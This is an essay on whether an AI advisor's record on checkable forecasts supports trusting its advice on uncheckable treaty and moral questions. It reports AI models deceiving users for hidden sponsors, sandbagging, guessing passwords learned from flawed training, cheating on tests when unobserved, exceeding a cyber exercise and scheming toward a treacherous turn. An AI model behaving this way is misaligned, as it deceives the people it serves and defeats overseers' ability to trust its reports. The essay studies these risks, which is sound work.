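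Some evidence also suggests that faults of judgement last longer than plain false reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of people used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. Anthropic found that the model, like earlier ones, showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work. This may be a lack of skill rather than a habit of overselling, but a client who couldn't judge novelty would get the same inflated claim either way.

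### Can a model hold back its effort?

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. In *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can overcome sandbagging and get a model to do a task it is capable of, provided that the model isn't wildly superhuman and people can check whether it has done the task.

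Carlsmith borrows an example from Carl Shulman. You have a computer that you don't know how to hack, and only someone who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on its screen. You can reward the model whenever a blue banana appears, without understanding how the model put it there. If the hypothesis is true and thorough training never produces a banana, the model probably can't hack the computer.

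The hypothesis needs an independent sign of what a model is able to do. If "able" just means that a little training would bring out the behaviour, the hypothesis is true by definition and gives the minister no information.

Carlsmith himself doubts that it holds for every checkable task. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, he points out that trainers may know what a finished job looks like without knowing how to reward the steps towards it. A model resisting its training might also avoid trying the behaviour the trainers want to reward.

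Even if the hypothesis is completely true, it doesn't cover (b). The training works because people can tell the performance they want from a worse one and reward the better one. Nobody can do that for advice about 2045, so developers can't use this training to get the advisor's best effort there. The advisor may still try equally hard on everything, but the argument from checking gives the minister no reason to think so.

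The minister would have to rely on what Carlsmith calls process-focused verification, which means judging a product by the process that produced it. For example, you can find out whether a solar cell works by testing it, or by noting that the company has made many other cells that worked. An advisor's track record is evidence of the second kind. But the minister has no way to test the treaty advice itself, as a buyer could test the new cell.

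Carlsmith thinks people will be able to check a lot of what they want from advanced AI, including a cure for cancer. For what they can't check, he suggests studying how performance carries over from one checkable area to another, then asking whether there is good reason to expect the same pattern in the uncheckable area. For the minister, a good score on forecasts would be only the start of such a study.

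Some people inside AI companies already worry that models secretly underperform. The news site Transformer quoted OpenAI as admitting that it probably couldn't catch GPT-6 Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it didn't like. This is one researcher's suspicion and not a measurement, but Williams is better placed than most people to notice.

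### Advice that serves somebody else

An advisor can work hard and still slant its advice. The post *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* discusses two possible causes. One is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The post compares a good advisor to a doctor, who serves the patient's health and not just the patient's preferences. The other is the developer's interest, since an AI company has an incentive to train away any concerns its models might express about AI development. That training would bias the models' advice on the subject.

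The post offers no data, but both worries fit the way training works. If the minister has spent years publicly demanding a fixed volume of water, they will probably welcome an advisor that recommends one. Unlike flattery in a scored forecast, flattery here might never be penalized.

Experiments have tested a third cause, which is that a business can instruct a model to favour its interests. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 four tasks, each with a secret second objective. In one, the model had to book flights for visitors to a conference, with hidden instructions to use only American Airlines, although its flights were far more expensive, and to keep this confidential. In others, it had to get a student to reveal an email address while tutoring, or share a user's location with an outsider while planning a day trip.

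GPT-4.1 achieved the hidden objective 45% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. It never admitted to having one when the experimenters then asked it directly. This shows that a model will serve a hidden sponsor and deny it, but the experiment doesn't measure how often companies give such instructions, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model.

Models still sometimes follow instructions like these. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. When instructed to say something it knew was false, it complied more often if it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. Anyone using an advisor through another company's product therefore has reason to ask what instructions that company has given it.

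A passenger can discover an overpriced flight by looking up other fares, but the minister has no similar way to discover that a treaty is worse than the alternatives. If a dam-building company had supplied the advisor, a small bias towards the third strategy, which involves building reservoirs, could easily look like a difference of opinion.

A model might also slant advice towards its own preferences. Greenblatt had heard that an earlier Anthropic model sometimes invented bad reasons for dismissing safety research it seemed to dislike. He briefly tried to reproduce this with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and couldn't, so the evidence is still anecdotal.

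### When honesty spreads

The most hopeful evidence comes from the second half of the same experiment. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether training a model to admit small mistakes would make it more honest about large ones. They wrote 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, and used each one twice:

1. In one version, the model answered correctly. The user asked whether the answer was true, and the model said yes.
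2. In the other, the model gave a false answer. The user asked the same thing, and the model admitted that the answer was false.

The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 short exchanges, which contained no secret objectives and no instructions to conceal anything. Then they gave it the same four tasks, which took 20 to 150 turns, and questioned it afterwards.

The trained model nearly always admitted that it had a hidden objective, even though its instructions still told it to keep the objective secret. Li and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The score rose from 0 before the extra training to 0.98 after it, out of a maximum of 1, and the model falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had no hidden objective.

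The details of the objective were harder to get. With follow-up questions, the experimenters recovered between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. On three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story to use if it let something slip made no difference to how much it revealed.

This much transfer from questions about school subjects is impressive. It suggests that a model's honesty in one area can be linked to its honesty in others, and so that good behaviour on checkable questions can carry over to uncheckable ones.

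But the training made the model honest only when someone asked. The model still pursued its hidden objectives, booking the expensive flights about as often as before and avoiding detection just as well.

The model could also read its hidden objective in its own instructions, whereas a habit of overselling learned in training would not be written down anywhere. If such a habit led the minister's advisor to favour popular recommendations, the advisor might sincerely deny doing so. Greenblatt's models often admitted to unfinished work when he asked, so direct questions are probably worth asking, but they can reveal only the gaps that the advisor knows about.

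### When bad habits spread

Bad behaviour can carry over too. While training Mythos 5.1 to operate computers through a screen and mouse, Anthropic found that a few tasks opened on a login page but gave the model no password. The model could get further by guessing common passwords, and sometimes by creating new access keys, so training rewarded it for breaking in.

Anthropic then tested its models in other computer environments that had not had this fault during training. Every model tried to guess passwords whenever it reached a login page. Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20% of attempts. Anthropic reviewed all its computer-use training environments and found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed these from future training until it could fix them.

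The faulty tasks may not have caused all of this. Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison with a model trained without them, and a very persistent model might guess passwords to finish a job even without that training. Still, Anthropic concluded that the habit had spread from training to new environments.

The company had tested new environments for such openings, but it used older, less capable models that couldn't find some of them. In an assessment of later security incidents, Anthropic wrote that this kind of cheating gets harder to reduce in training as models advance. An advisor capable enough to be useful on (b) is also more likely to find ways of earning approval that its developer never noticed.

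### What the minister can infer from each

If habits such as candour and overselling partly carry over from one subject to another, the advisor's conduct on checkable questions is evidence about its conduct on uncheckable ones. But good conduct is weaker evidence than bad, because an advisor that only seeks approval will also be honest where people check.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a candid advisor reports honestly on 99% of easily checked questions and an approval-seeking one on 97%. Ten honest reports in a row would multiply the odds that an advisor is candid by (0.99/0.97)^10, or about 1.2. One dishonest report would divide those odds by 3, because the approval-seeking advisor gives such reports three times as often. It would take about 54 more honest reports to restore them.

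Honesty is much stronger evidence of candor where cheating would have been tempting. Suppose the staff need a week to check whether a report is honest, and on such questions the candid advisor reports honestly 95% of the time and the other 60%. Ten honest reports would then multiply the odds that the advisor is the candid one by about 99. This works only if the advisor can't tell which reports the staff will check.

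Some bad conduct is a poor guide to (b) too. Opus 4.5 often stopped work just before it ran out of working memory, and Greenblatt suspects that it partly learned this habit from training software that handled the limit badly. A fault like that might never affect a short memo on a treaty. Hiding a known gap in an analysis is much more worrying, because it would help win approval for a memo as much as for a program, and the minister would find it much harder to catch.

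## Could an AI earn trust where it is checked and exploit it where it is not?

An advisor might hide a gap without any plan, because its graders rewarded hiding gaps. It would be more troubling if an advisor were honest with the minister now in order to mislead the minister later. AI safety researchers call this scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden aim, including by behaving well when observed. A scheming advisor might well have an excellent track record, because it would build one to gain the minister's trust.

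### A friend, an enemy and two rounds

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the human version of this problem. A client must decide whether to trust an advisor whose motives are unknown, judging only by what the advisor does. The advisor may be a friend, who wants what the client wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Either can become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so an enemy may give good advice for a long time, until they gain more by exploiting the client's trust than by keeping it.

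A two-round version, much simpler than Sobel's, shows how this works. The client asks one question in each round, with a stake of 1 in the first and K in the second. If the advice is true, the client gains the stake. If it is false, the client loses the stake to the enemy, who gains nothing by telling the truth. After the first round, the client learns whether the advice was true and, if the advisor lied, ignores it in the second. At the start, the client thinks it 90% likely that the advisor is a friend.

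The enemy has two sensible plans:

- Lie at once, which gains 1 now and nothing later.
- Tell the truth first and lie in the second round, which gains K later. If a gain of 1 in the second round is worth d today, this plan is worth d × K.

The enemy therefore tells the truth first whenever d × K is more than 1. Let d be 0.9 and K be 10. Waiting is worth 9 and lying at once is worth 1, so every enemy waits. A friend and an enemy are then equally certain to give an honest first answer, and by Bayes's theorem the chance that an honest advisor is a friend is:

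0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9

The client has learned nothing. If K is 0.5 instead, waiting is worth only 0.45, so enemies lie in the first round, and an advisor that tells the truth then must be a friend. If enemies differ in patience and only half of them wait, an honest first answer raises the probability that the advisor is a friend from 0.90 to about 0.95.

So an honest record is most informative when little is at stake afterwards, which is when the client needs it least. The minister is in the opposite position, because a twenty-year treaty matters far more than a forecast of next month's grain price. An advisor that planned to mislead the minister about the treaty would have every reason to get the grain prices right. A thousand accurate forecasts would be no better evidence against such a plan than one, just as they could not shift the odds between general and selective reliability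 earlier.

The client can still have good reason to listen. With K at 10, acting on the second answer gains the client 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average. More generally, a client who is 90% sure the advisor is a friend should act on the advice unless the harm from a betrayal would be more than nine times the benefit of good advice. Bad advice on grain prices would rarely do that much harm, but a treaty that left cities without water might.

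An enemy is also worse than the selectively reliable advisor, which only guessed at uncheckable questions. If the minister faces a 0.22 chance of an enemy that always recommends the worst of the three strategies, instead of the same chance of a selectively reliable advisor, the chance of getting the best strategy falls from about 81% to about 74%. The chance that the advisor is bad and leads the minister to the worst strategy changes more, rising from 7% to 22%.

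### Does a great reputation keep an advisor honest?

An advisor with a lot of reputation to lose might guard it carefully. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) models an advisor such as a health agency that issues warnings about a disease. The agency either follows a fixed and fairly honest policy or acts strategically because it wants the public to take precautions whether or not the risk is high. The public wants to take precautions only when the risk is high. After each announcement, everyone learns whether the risk was high.

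In the equilibrium that is best for the agency, a strategic agency with a very high reputation always lies, and the public reasonably believes it because it is nearly sure the agency is the honest type. At lower reputations, the strategic agency sometimes tells the truth as an investment in its reputation. In the paper's computations, it usually becomes less likely to tell the truth as its reputation improves.

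An advisor with a better reputation is therefore more likely to be honest, but can do more harm if it is dishonest. This result comes from a simplified model with one specific conflict of interest, but it is still a good reason not to treat a strong reputation as a guarantee.

### When the betrayal leaves no trace

In these models, the client finds out about a lie and can react. On question (b), the choice of treaty strategy, the minister might never find out. Suppose the client asks a checkable question and an uncheckable one in each round. The enemy can answer the first honestly and lie on the second, building its reputation and betraying the client in the same round instead of having to choose between them.

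The enemy's total gain depends on how likely its lies are to come to light. Say each uncheckable lie gains it K and has a chance c of coming out, in which case the client leaves for good. The value V of carrying on like this is K now, plus the discounted value of being in the same position next round if the lie stays hidden:

V = K + d × (1 − c) × V, so V = K / (1 − d × (1 − c))

When d is 0.9, an enemy whose lies are always discovered gains K once. If each lie has a 10% chance of being discovered, the enemy gains about 5.3K. If its lies are never discovered, it gains 10K and its record stays perfect. In the two-round game, the fear of losing the client's trust kept the enemy honest for a while, but that fear has no effect on lies that nobody can discover.

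Even a visible disaster might not expose the advisor. If the country runs short of water in 2045, the cause could be bad advice, a dry decade or an unforeseeable coup upstream. An honest advisor's clients will sometimes run short of water too.

*Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers whose private information about an asset is imperfect, so that even honest advisers are sometimes wrong. An opportunist can therefore mix lies with truth and pass off the lies as honest mistakes. Benabou and Laroque showed that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding them out.

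Detection can be slow. Suppose an honest advisor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and an opportunist has equally good information but reverses its answer one time in ten. The opportunist will be right 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the time. A client would need about 285 scored answers on average to shift the odds between the two by a factor of 20. A ministry could collect that many grain-price forecasts in a few years, but it signs far too few river treaties to test the advisor's advice on them this way.

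Benabou and Laroque concluded that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary where people can't easily verify an adviser's truthfulness. Such restrictions reduce what the adviser can gain by lying, so they don't depend on catching the lie. The same reasoning would count against taking treaty advice from a system supplied by a dam builder.

### Can reputation work without checking?

The theory gives some grounds for optimism. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) studies the case where clients see an advisor's past messages but never learn whether they were true. This is very close to the minister's problem with strategic advice.

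Suppose half of all proposed treaties are worth signing, and clients can see only that the advisor recommends signing half the time. They couldn't tell from this record whether the advisor studies each treaty and reports honestly, tosses a coin, or recommends signing all and only the treaties not worth signing, because all three would produce the same pattern.

Luo and Wolitzky showed that a sufficiently patient advisor can nevertheless earn the benefits of an honest reputation. The main condition is that, of all the ways to recommend signing half the time, the advisor does best by recommending the right treaties. Clients who know this can rule out the coin-tosser and the saboteur, because the advisor would do worse by acting like either. If an advisor cares only about what its clients do, and not about whether it suits the facts, a small disadvantage to lying can be enough to meet the condition.

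Unfortunately, an enemy that wants the country to sign bad treaties does best by recommending the wrong half. To rely on this result, the minister would already have to know roughly what the advisor wants. If the developer could show that lying leaves the system even slightly worse off and that it has no stake in the outcome, the minister would have some evidence that the forecasts can't provide.

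### Starting small

People who doubt a new partner often start with small stakes and raise them gradually, hoping that an enemy will betray them early, when the damage is small. In the two-round game, an enemy prefers to strike now if the next stake, after discounting, is smaller than the present one, so for this approach to work, the stakes must grow by a factor of less than 1/d per round.

The client can raise the stakes quite quickly if the enemy is impatient, but has to raise them so slowly against a patient enemy that the test becomes useless. The table shows how many rounds it takes to raise the stake from 1 to 1,000 while still giving the enemy a reason to strike at the beginning.

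| Value today of a gain of 1 next round | Growth per round must stay below | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | At least 66 |
| 0.99 | 1% | At least 688 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | At least 6,905 |

At one round a week, the first schedule takes over a year, the second 13 years and the third more than a century. A minister who tests an advisor on a thousand grain prices and then hands it the treaty has chosen about the worst schedule possible, because the stakes stay low for a long time and then rise enormously in one step.

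Growing stakes can also give a biased party a reason to behave well now, because bigger decisions may come later. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) found that when the potential conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both parties is to start with small stakes and let them grow. The larger the potential conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. In the paper's model the client may have a hidden bias, but a biased advisor would presumably face a similar incentive.

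Raising the stakes quickly encourages an advisor to behave well for now, while raising them slowly exposes bad intentions. A ministry has to decide which it wants, because the fast schedule will produce a reassuring record whether or not the advisor is trustworthy. Neither schedule helps much with uncheckable advice, since the ministry can't detect a lie about an uncheckable question even when the stakes are small.

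### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the AI version of this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined developers testing an AI system in a confined setting and releasing it if it behaved well. A sufficiently intelligent system with unfriendly aims would realise that it had to behave well to be released. It would cooperate while it was weak, then turn on people once it was too strong for them to stop. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

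In Sobel's terms, K grows on its own as the system becomes more capable and people give it more to do. Bostrom also suggested why a society might let this happen even while paying attention to the evidence. Early systems would have accidents, such as crashes of driverless vehicles, and smarter systems would have fewer. People would reasonably conclude from years of accurate data that smarter AI is safer, but the data would not cover what happens after the turn.

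He noted that a turn doesn't require a plan. A system that aims to make its sponsor happy might at first do so by being useful, because it knows no other way. If it later found a way to stimulate the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain directly, it would switch, even though it had never pretended to have any other aim. In a milder version, an AI advisor might learn that a client's satisfaction depends more on the tone of a strategic memo than on its contents.

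The planned version is the one that would make a track record worthless, and it rests on several assumptions about the system.

### Does the system have lasting aims?

The enemy in Sobel's model has the same goal in both rounds and gives up a gain in the first to get more in the second. A system that only seeks approval for each answer as it comes has no reason to do this, and neither does a system that is only a jumble of habits, such as the overselling discussed earlier.

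Much of the bad behaviour researchers have seen looks impatient. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, from estimating the market to planning the launch. An AI supervisor gave feedback and kept a running score of how much it trusted the model. Unexpected events, such as the loss of research data, put the model under pressure. Afterwards, an independent auditor searched the whole history for deception.

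Some models that had seemed honest in short tests deceived the supervisor substantially over the longer project. They did so more under pressure, and one deception often led to another. The deception consistently lowered the supervisor's trust, so these models gave up trust to get through the next task, whereas Sobel's enemy uses its early rounds to build it. This was a simulation with models from 2025, so newer systems may behave differently.

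This evidence is limited because researchers catch the impatient deceivers, while a model waiting for a bigger opportunity would have looked like an honest one.

A lasting aim could also come from outside the model, as GPT-4.1's hidden objectives did. A company or foreign government that controlled an advisor's instructions could keep it honest for years, then change the instructions in the week of the treaty. We can take this possibility seriously without a theory of AI motivation, because the plan to exploit the trust would belong to a familiar kind of human organisation.

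### Can it tell when somebody is checking?

An adversarial AI that can't tell which questions will be checked must either answer all of them honestly or risk being caught. Many researchers therefore study whether models can tell when they are being tested.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from showing almost no awareness of tests to showing nearly as much as American models within a few months.

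A model can suspect it is being tested without being able to tell tests from real conversations. If it has this suspicion in 96% of both, the suspicion doesn't help it tell them apart, but if it has it in 96% of tests and only 10% of real conversations, it can sort them rather well.

Some models are also bad at telling simulated situations from real ones. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently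 attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

A careful schemer would discriminate better than that. It also shows that suspicion of a test doesn't always make a model behave better, because "this is probably only a test" can be an excuse as well as a reason for caution.

Two other studies looked at whether models' beliefs about testing change their behavior, and got different results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where the models met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a treacherous model would do better in them. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised its success rate a lot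 if the description was correct and lowered it a lot if the description was wrong.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, in which two Anthropic models were given a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs, and in 53% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models on most of a set of similar traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with loopholes. It seemed about as prone to exploiting weak graders as Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5.

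This is the closest result here to selective honesty in a current model, though it comes from adding one sentence to one task. That sentence may also have served partly as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. Both studies still suggest that models adjust their behavior to what appears to be measured, an ability Sobel's enemy would need.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. cheema calls this property "evaluation invariance" and argues that it matters more than whether a model notices tests. That seems right, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm if it behaves the same either way.

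This line of research, though, may overstate what an advisor would need to work out in order to deceive the minister. Telling a test from real use is difficult, but it is often easy to tell from a question itself whether the answer can be checked. Any competent advisor can see that question (a) will soon have an answer and that much of question (b) never will. An advisor could therefore know where it is safe to lie even if it were completely wrong about which conversations are tests.

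### Do copies act alike?

Sobel's enemy is one person, whereas thousands of clients may consult copies of the same AI model. This helps the clients if they tell each other about the lies they discover. Suppose copies of an advisor mislead 1,000 ministries, and each lie has an independent 1% chance of being discovered. The chance that at least one is discovered is over 99.99%, and that discovery would damage the reputation of every copy. Copies that shared an aim would therefore risk much more with each lie than a single enemy would.

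Running many copies of a model also makes a pretence harder to keep up. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs of the same exercise, so identical models don't always do the same thing in nearly identical circumstances. If a popular advisor had a hidden aim and even one copy in a thousand acted on it too soon, the pretence would fail quickly.

But if the developer then trains the model until the early betrayals stop, it may have removed the hidden aim, or it may have taught the model to hide it better. The record would look the same in both cases. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a disagreement of this kind between Anthropic and AISI. Both agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being evaluated.

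Comparing answers also fails when there is nothing to check them against. Even a thousand lies will go undetected if each one has no chance of being detected. And if every copy of the AI has the same slant, asking another copy will only repeat it.

### Would it wait?

Waiting is risky for an AI system because its developer may replace it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and a successor by November. If a model has only a 5% chance of still being in use when a higher-stakes question arrives, waiting is worthwhile only if that question is worth more than 20 times the present one. Further training might also change the model's aims before it could act on them. These are good reasons to expect a scheming model to act early, unless it cares about what its successors will achieve or expects them to share its aims.

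A model that was waiting might also give itself away by writing down its reasoning, which people and other AI systems can read. This protection is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a decline in several of the properties that let people keep track of what AI systems are doing. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than anticipated. Finding no signs of scheming is therefore becoming less reassuring, though the decline isn't evidence that any model is scheming.

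The argument about waiting applies only to betrayals that somebody would notice. An advisor whose clients already ask it uncheckable questions does not need to wait, so its short working life would protect the minister much less.

### How much comfort is a low risk rating?

Developers have more evidence about a model's motivation than any client, because they see the training and can examine signals inside the model. So far they have not rated the danger as high. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Anthropic rated that model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Anthropic also said that the model was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

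The rating deserves some weight. Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in a favourable rating, but it also published the finding that makes the rating less certain. The larger problem for the minister is that the rating is about dramatic misconduct. A slight, lasting tilt towards one treaty strategy would be very different from what such assessments are designed to find, and much harder to detect.

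Suppose the minister nevertheless takes "low" to mean a 1% chance that the advisor is an enemy. By the reasoning of the two-round game, the minister should act on its advice unless a betrayal would do more than 99 times as much harm as good advice would do good. Most questions a government asks would easily pass that test, but the question of how to divide the country's main river might not. The thousand forecasts can't lower the 1% if an enemy would also have answered them honestly.

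## Can a factual record support advice about values?

Suppose the minister somehow learned that the advisor was honest, worked hard on every question and had no hidden aims. Its record would then be good evidence that it was right on many factual questions. But question (c) asks how much hardship people should accept now for the sake of later generations. An advisor could know exactly what rationing would do to every farm in the valley and still be wrong about whether the rationing was worthwhile.

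### Weather apps and moral experts

The philosopher Sarah McGrath explains why moral advisors are hard to score by contrasting moral experts with weather apps. Pierson and Gibert interviewed her for *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. If an app predicts rain in the next half hour, she points out, you can go outside and see, without knowing any meteorology or consulting a second app.

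Moral advice has no independent check. McGrath gives the example of two philosophers who disagree, Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard. Singer is a utilitarian, who thinks the suffering of people and animals matters most, while Korsgaard follows Kant and looks for principles that everyone could act on. The only way to decide which of them is more reliable is to use your own moral judgement, which is what you wanted help with. Pierson and Gibert add that a person with no sense of direction can still find a good navigator, but a person with bad moral judgement will probably pick experts who share it.

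Credentials don't guarantee that an advisor is right about moral questions. Singer describes moral experts as people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, have the relevant facts and have time to think. An AI advisor might easily meet that standard. But McGrath points out that philosophy professors who meet it disagree with each other about all kinds of moral questions, so some of them must be wrong. Cholbi also argues that the conditions for being a moral expert can't be independent of moral theory.

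McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents doubts about moral experts as a problem for moral realism, the view that moral questions have right answers whatever anyone thinks. If moral questions have such answers, some people should be better than others at finding them, and relying on those people should seem as normal as relying on a geographer. Yet it seems odd for a man to say that he is a vegetarian only because his wife told him eating meat is wrong, though it wouldn't seem odd if he had turned left because she told him to.

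McGrath thinks the difficulty of identifying moral experts is a matter of degree. She doesn't conclude that moral questions have no right answers, or that nobody can learn them from someone else. But the difficulty is serious for the minister, who has a thousand scored forecasts and no scored moral judgements.

### Partial checks

Some moral questions are easy enough to use as a test. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing babies for fun is wrong, and an advisor that disagreed would fail. An advisor should also reject letting children starve today to make rich people slightly richer in 2150. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, would both pass, so such a test can rule out terrible advisors but doesn't help much in choosing among the rest.

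AI models also do well on harder cases. Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that they beat people, including philosophers, at picking out the morally relevant features of written cases, and roughly matched experts at writing criteria for marking answers to moral dilemmas. However, Lazar's research group assumes that people in a liberal democracy can reasonably disagree about deep moral questions, so it scores whether answers are well reasoned and socially acceptable, not whether they are right. Two advisors could give opposite answers to (c) and both get full marks. A high score is therefore a good reason to listen to an advisor's arguments, but a much weaker reason to adopt its conclusion.

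Consistency is easier to test because nobody needs to know the right answer. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, took 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against it. They simulated 48,000 conversations with four leading models, varying things that shouldn't matter:

- Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the model's recommendation in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model.
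- Presenting the reasons in two messages instead of one reversed it in 10–24% of cases.
- When the user stated a view at the start, three of the four models moved towards it, by 2–6.5% of the rating scale on average. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

Adding small talk about the weather made no difference. Tennant and colleagues compare a model that changes its verdict for such reasons to one that gets 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3. The comparison is a little harsh, because they chose dilemmas with no obvious answer, where a small change could alter a close judgement. But (c) is that kind of dilemma too. The minister could ask the advisor about it twice, once mentioning the farmers first and once the grandchildren, and see whether the answer changes.

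Lazar describes a test of whether a model's values are coherent. The researchers wrote sets of seven statements, each clearly better than the last. A set might describe plans that save ten villages, twenty villages, and so on. The model then chose between each statement and an unrelated one. A model with coherent values should choose the villages more often as their number rises. The best models scored 70–80%, and they seemed less coherent on subjects further from their alignment training. A twenty-year water treaty may well be one of those subjects.

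Even a perfectly consistent advisor could have terrible values. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) accepts that defenders of slavery could probably have made most of their positions logically consistent.

Sherman's better reply to McGrath is that many moral views depend on factual mistakes. False beliefs about race helped support American slavery, and people who know those beliefs are false have an advantage over people who held them. McGrath accepts that abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' judgement.

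An advisor's factual record can support its moral advice to the extent that the moral disagreement is really about facts. Suppose a minister opposes water rationing on the grounds that cheap desalination will soon make it unnecessary. If the advisor has a strong record on the cost of new technology and thinks this very unlikely, the minister has lost a reason for opposing rationing.

Schools of moral thought also have track records of a sort. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were ahead of their time, Bentham on animals and Mill on women. Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath whether this supports the utilitarians who now want people to give more weight to future generations. She said that, in fairness, it does, though one would have to compare the records of Kantians and others. This is only a small point in favour of accepting more hardship now for their sake, because people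 judge the utilitarians' record by today's moral views, so it is not an independent check either.

### Should anyone defer about right and wrong?

Suppose the minister found good evidence that the advisor was reliable on moral questions. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that adults would still have strong reasons not to defer to it, though she allowed exceptions. Her 2013 survey, *Moral Testimony*, explains that deferring can give you a true moral belief but not moral understanding. To understand why something is wrong, you must be able to explain it in your own words and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. You develop these abilities mainly through practice.

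Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it lets people judge new cases correctly. If the advisor tells the minister to accept harvest losses of up to 10%, the minister may not know what to do when a drought makes a 12% loss unavoidable. Understanding also lets people act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right has done the right thing, but Hills thinks the action lacks moral worth.

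On this view, even a perfect moral record wouldn't give the minister understanding, so the advisor's lack of one isn't the main problem. But Hills doesn't object to taking advice and thinking it through. An advisor that sets out the strongest arguments about later generations could improve the minister's understanding, whether or not anyone has scored its conclusions.

According to the summary in *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. This duty can require them to defer to a moral expert who is more likely to be right. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, finds this persuasive when someone reasonably believes that the other person is better placed to judge, and says that refusing to defer could then be reckless.

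That belief is exactly what the minister has trouble justifying. Suppose (c) comes down to a yes-or-no choice about rationing, and the minister would get such questions right 70% of the time. If the advisor's ability extends to moral questions, it is right 90% of the time, and if not, it is right 50% of the time. Let x be the chance that its ability extends that far. Deferring lowers the risk of doing wrong only if:

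0.9x + 0.5(1 − x) > 0.7, so x > 0.5

The thousand forecasts don't provide a value for x. But nobody has scored the minister's moral judgement either, so the 70% is also a guess. Hills similarly argues that general doubts about the reliability of moral judgement apply to one's own as much as to anyone else's. The missing record is therefore a reason for the minister to be less confident in both their own judgement and the advisor's, and doesn't by itself favour the minister's.

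One option is to treat the advisor as an equal. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference seems suspicious when two people have the same facts and are equally intelligent and unbiased. It makes little sense to replace your own view with an equal's, but many philosophers think you should move towards it. If the minister thinks farmers should accept losing 5% of their harvests and the advisor thinks 15%, the minister might settle near 10%. This seems a reasonable way to treat an advisor with good arguments and no moral record, though it still assumes that the advisor is an equal.

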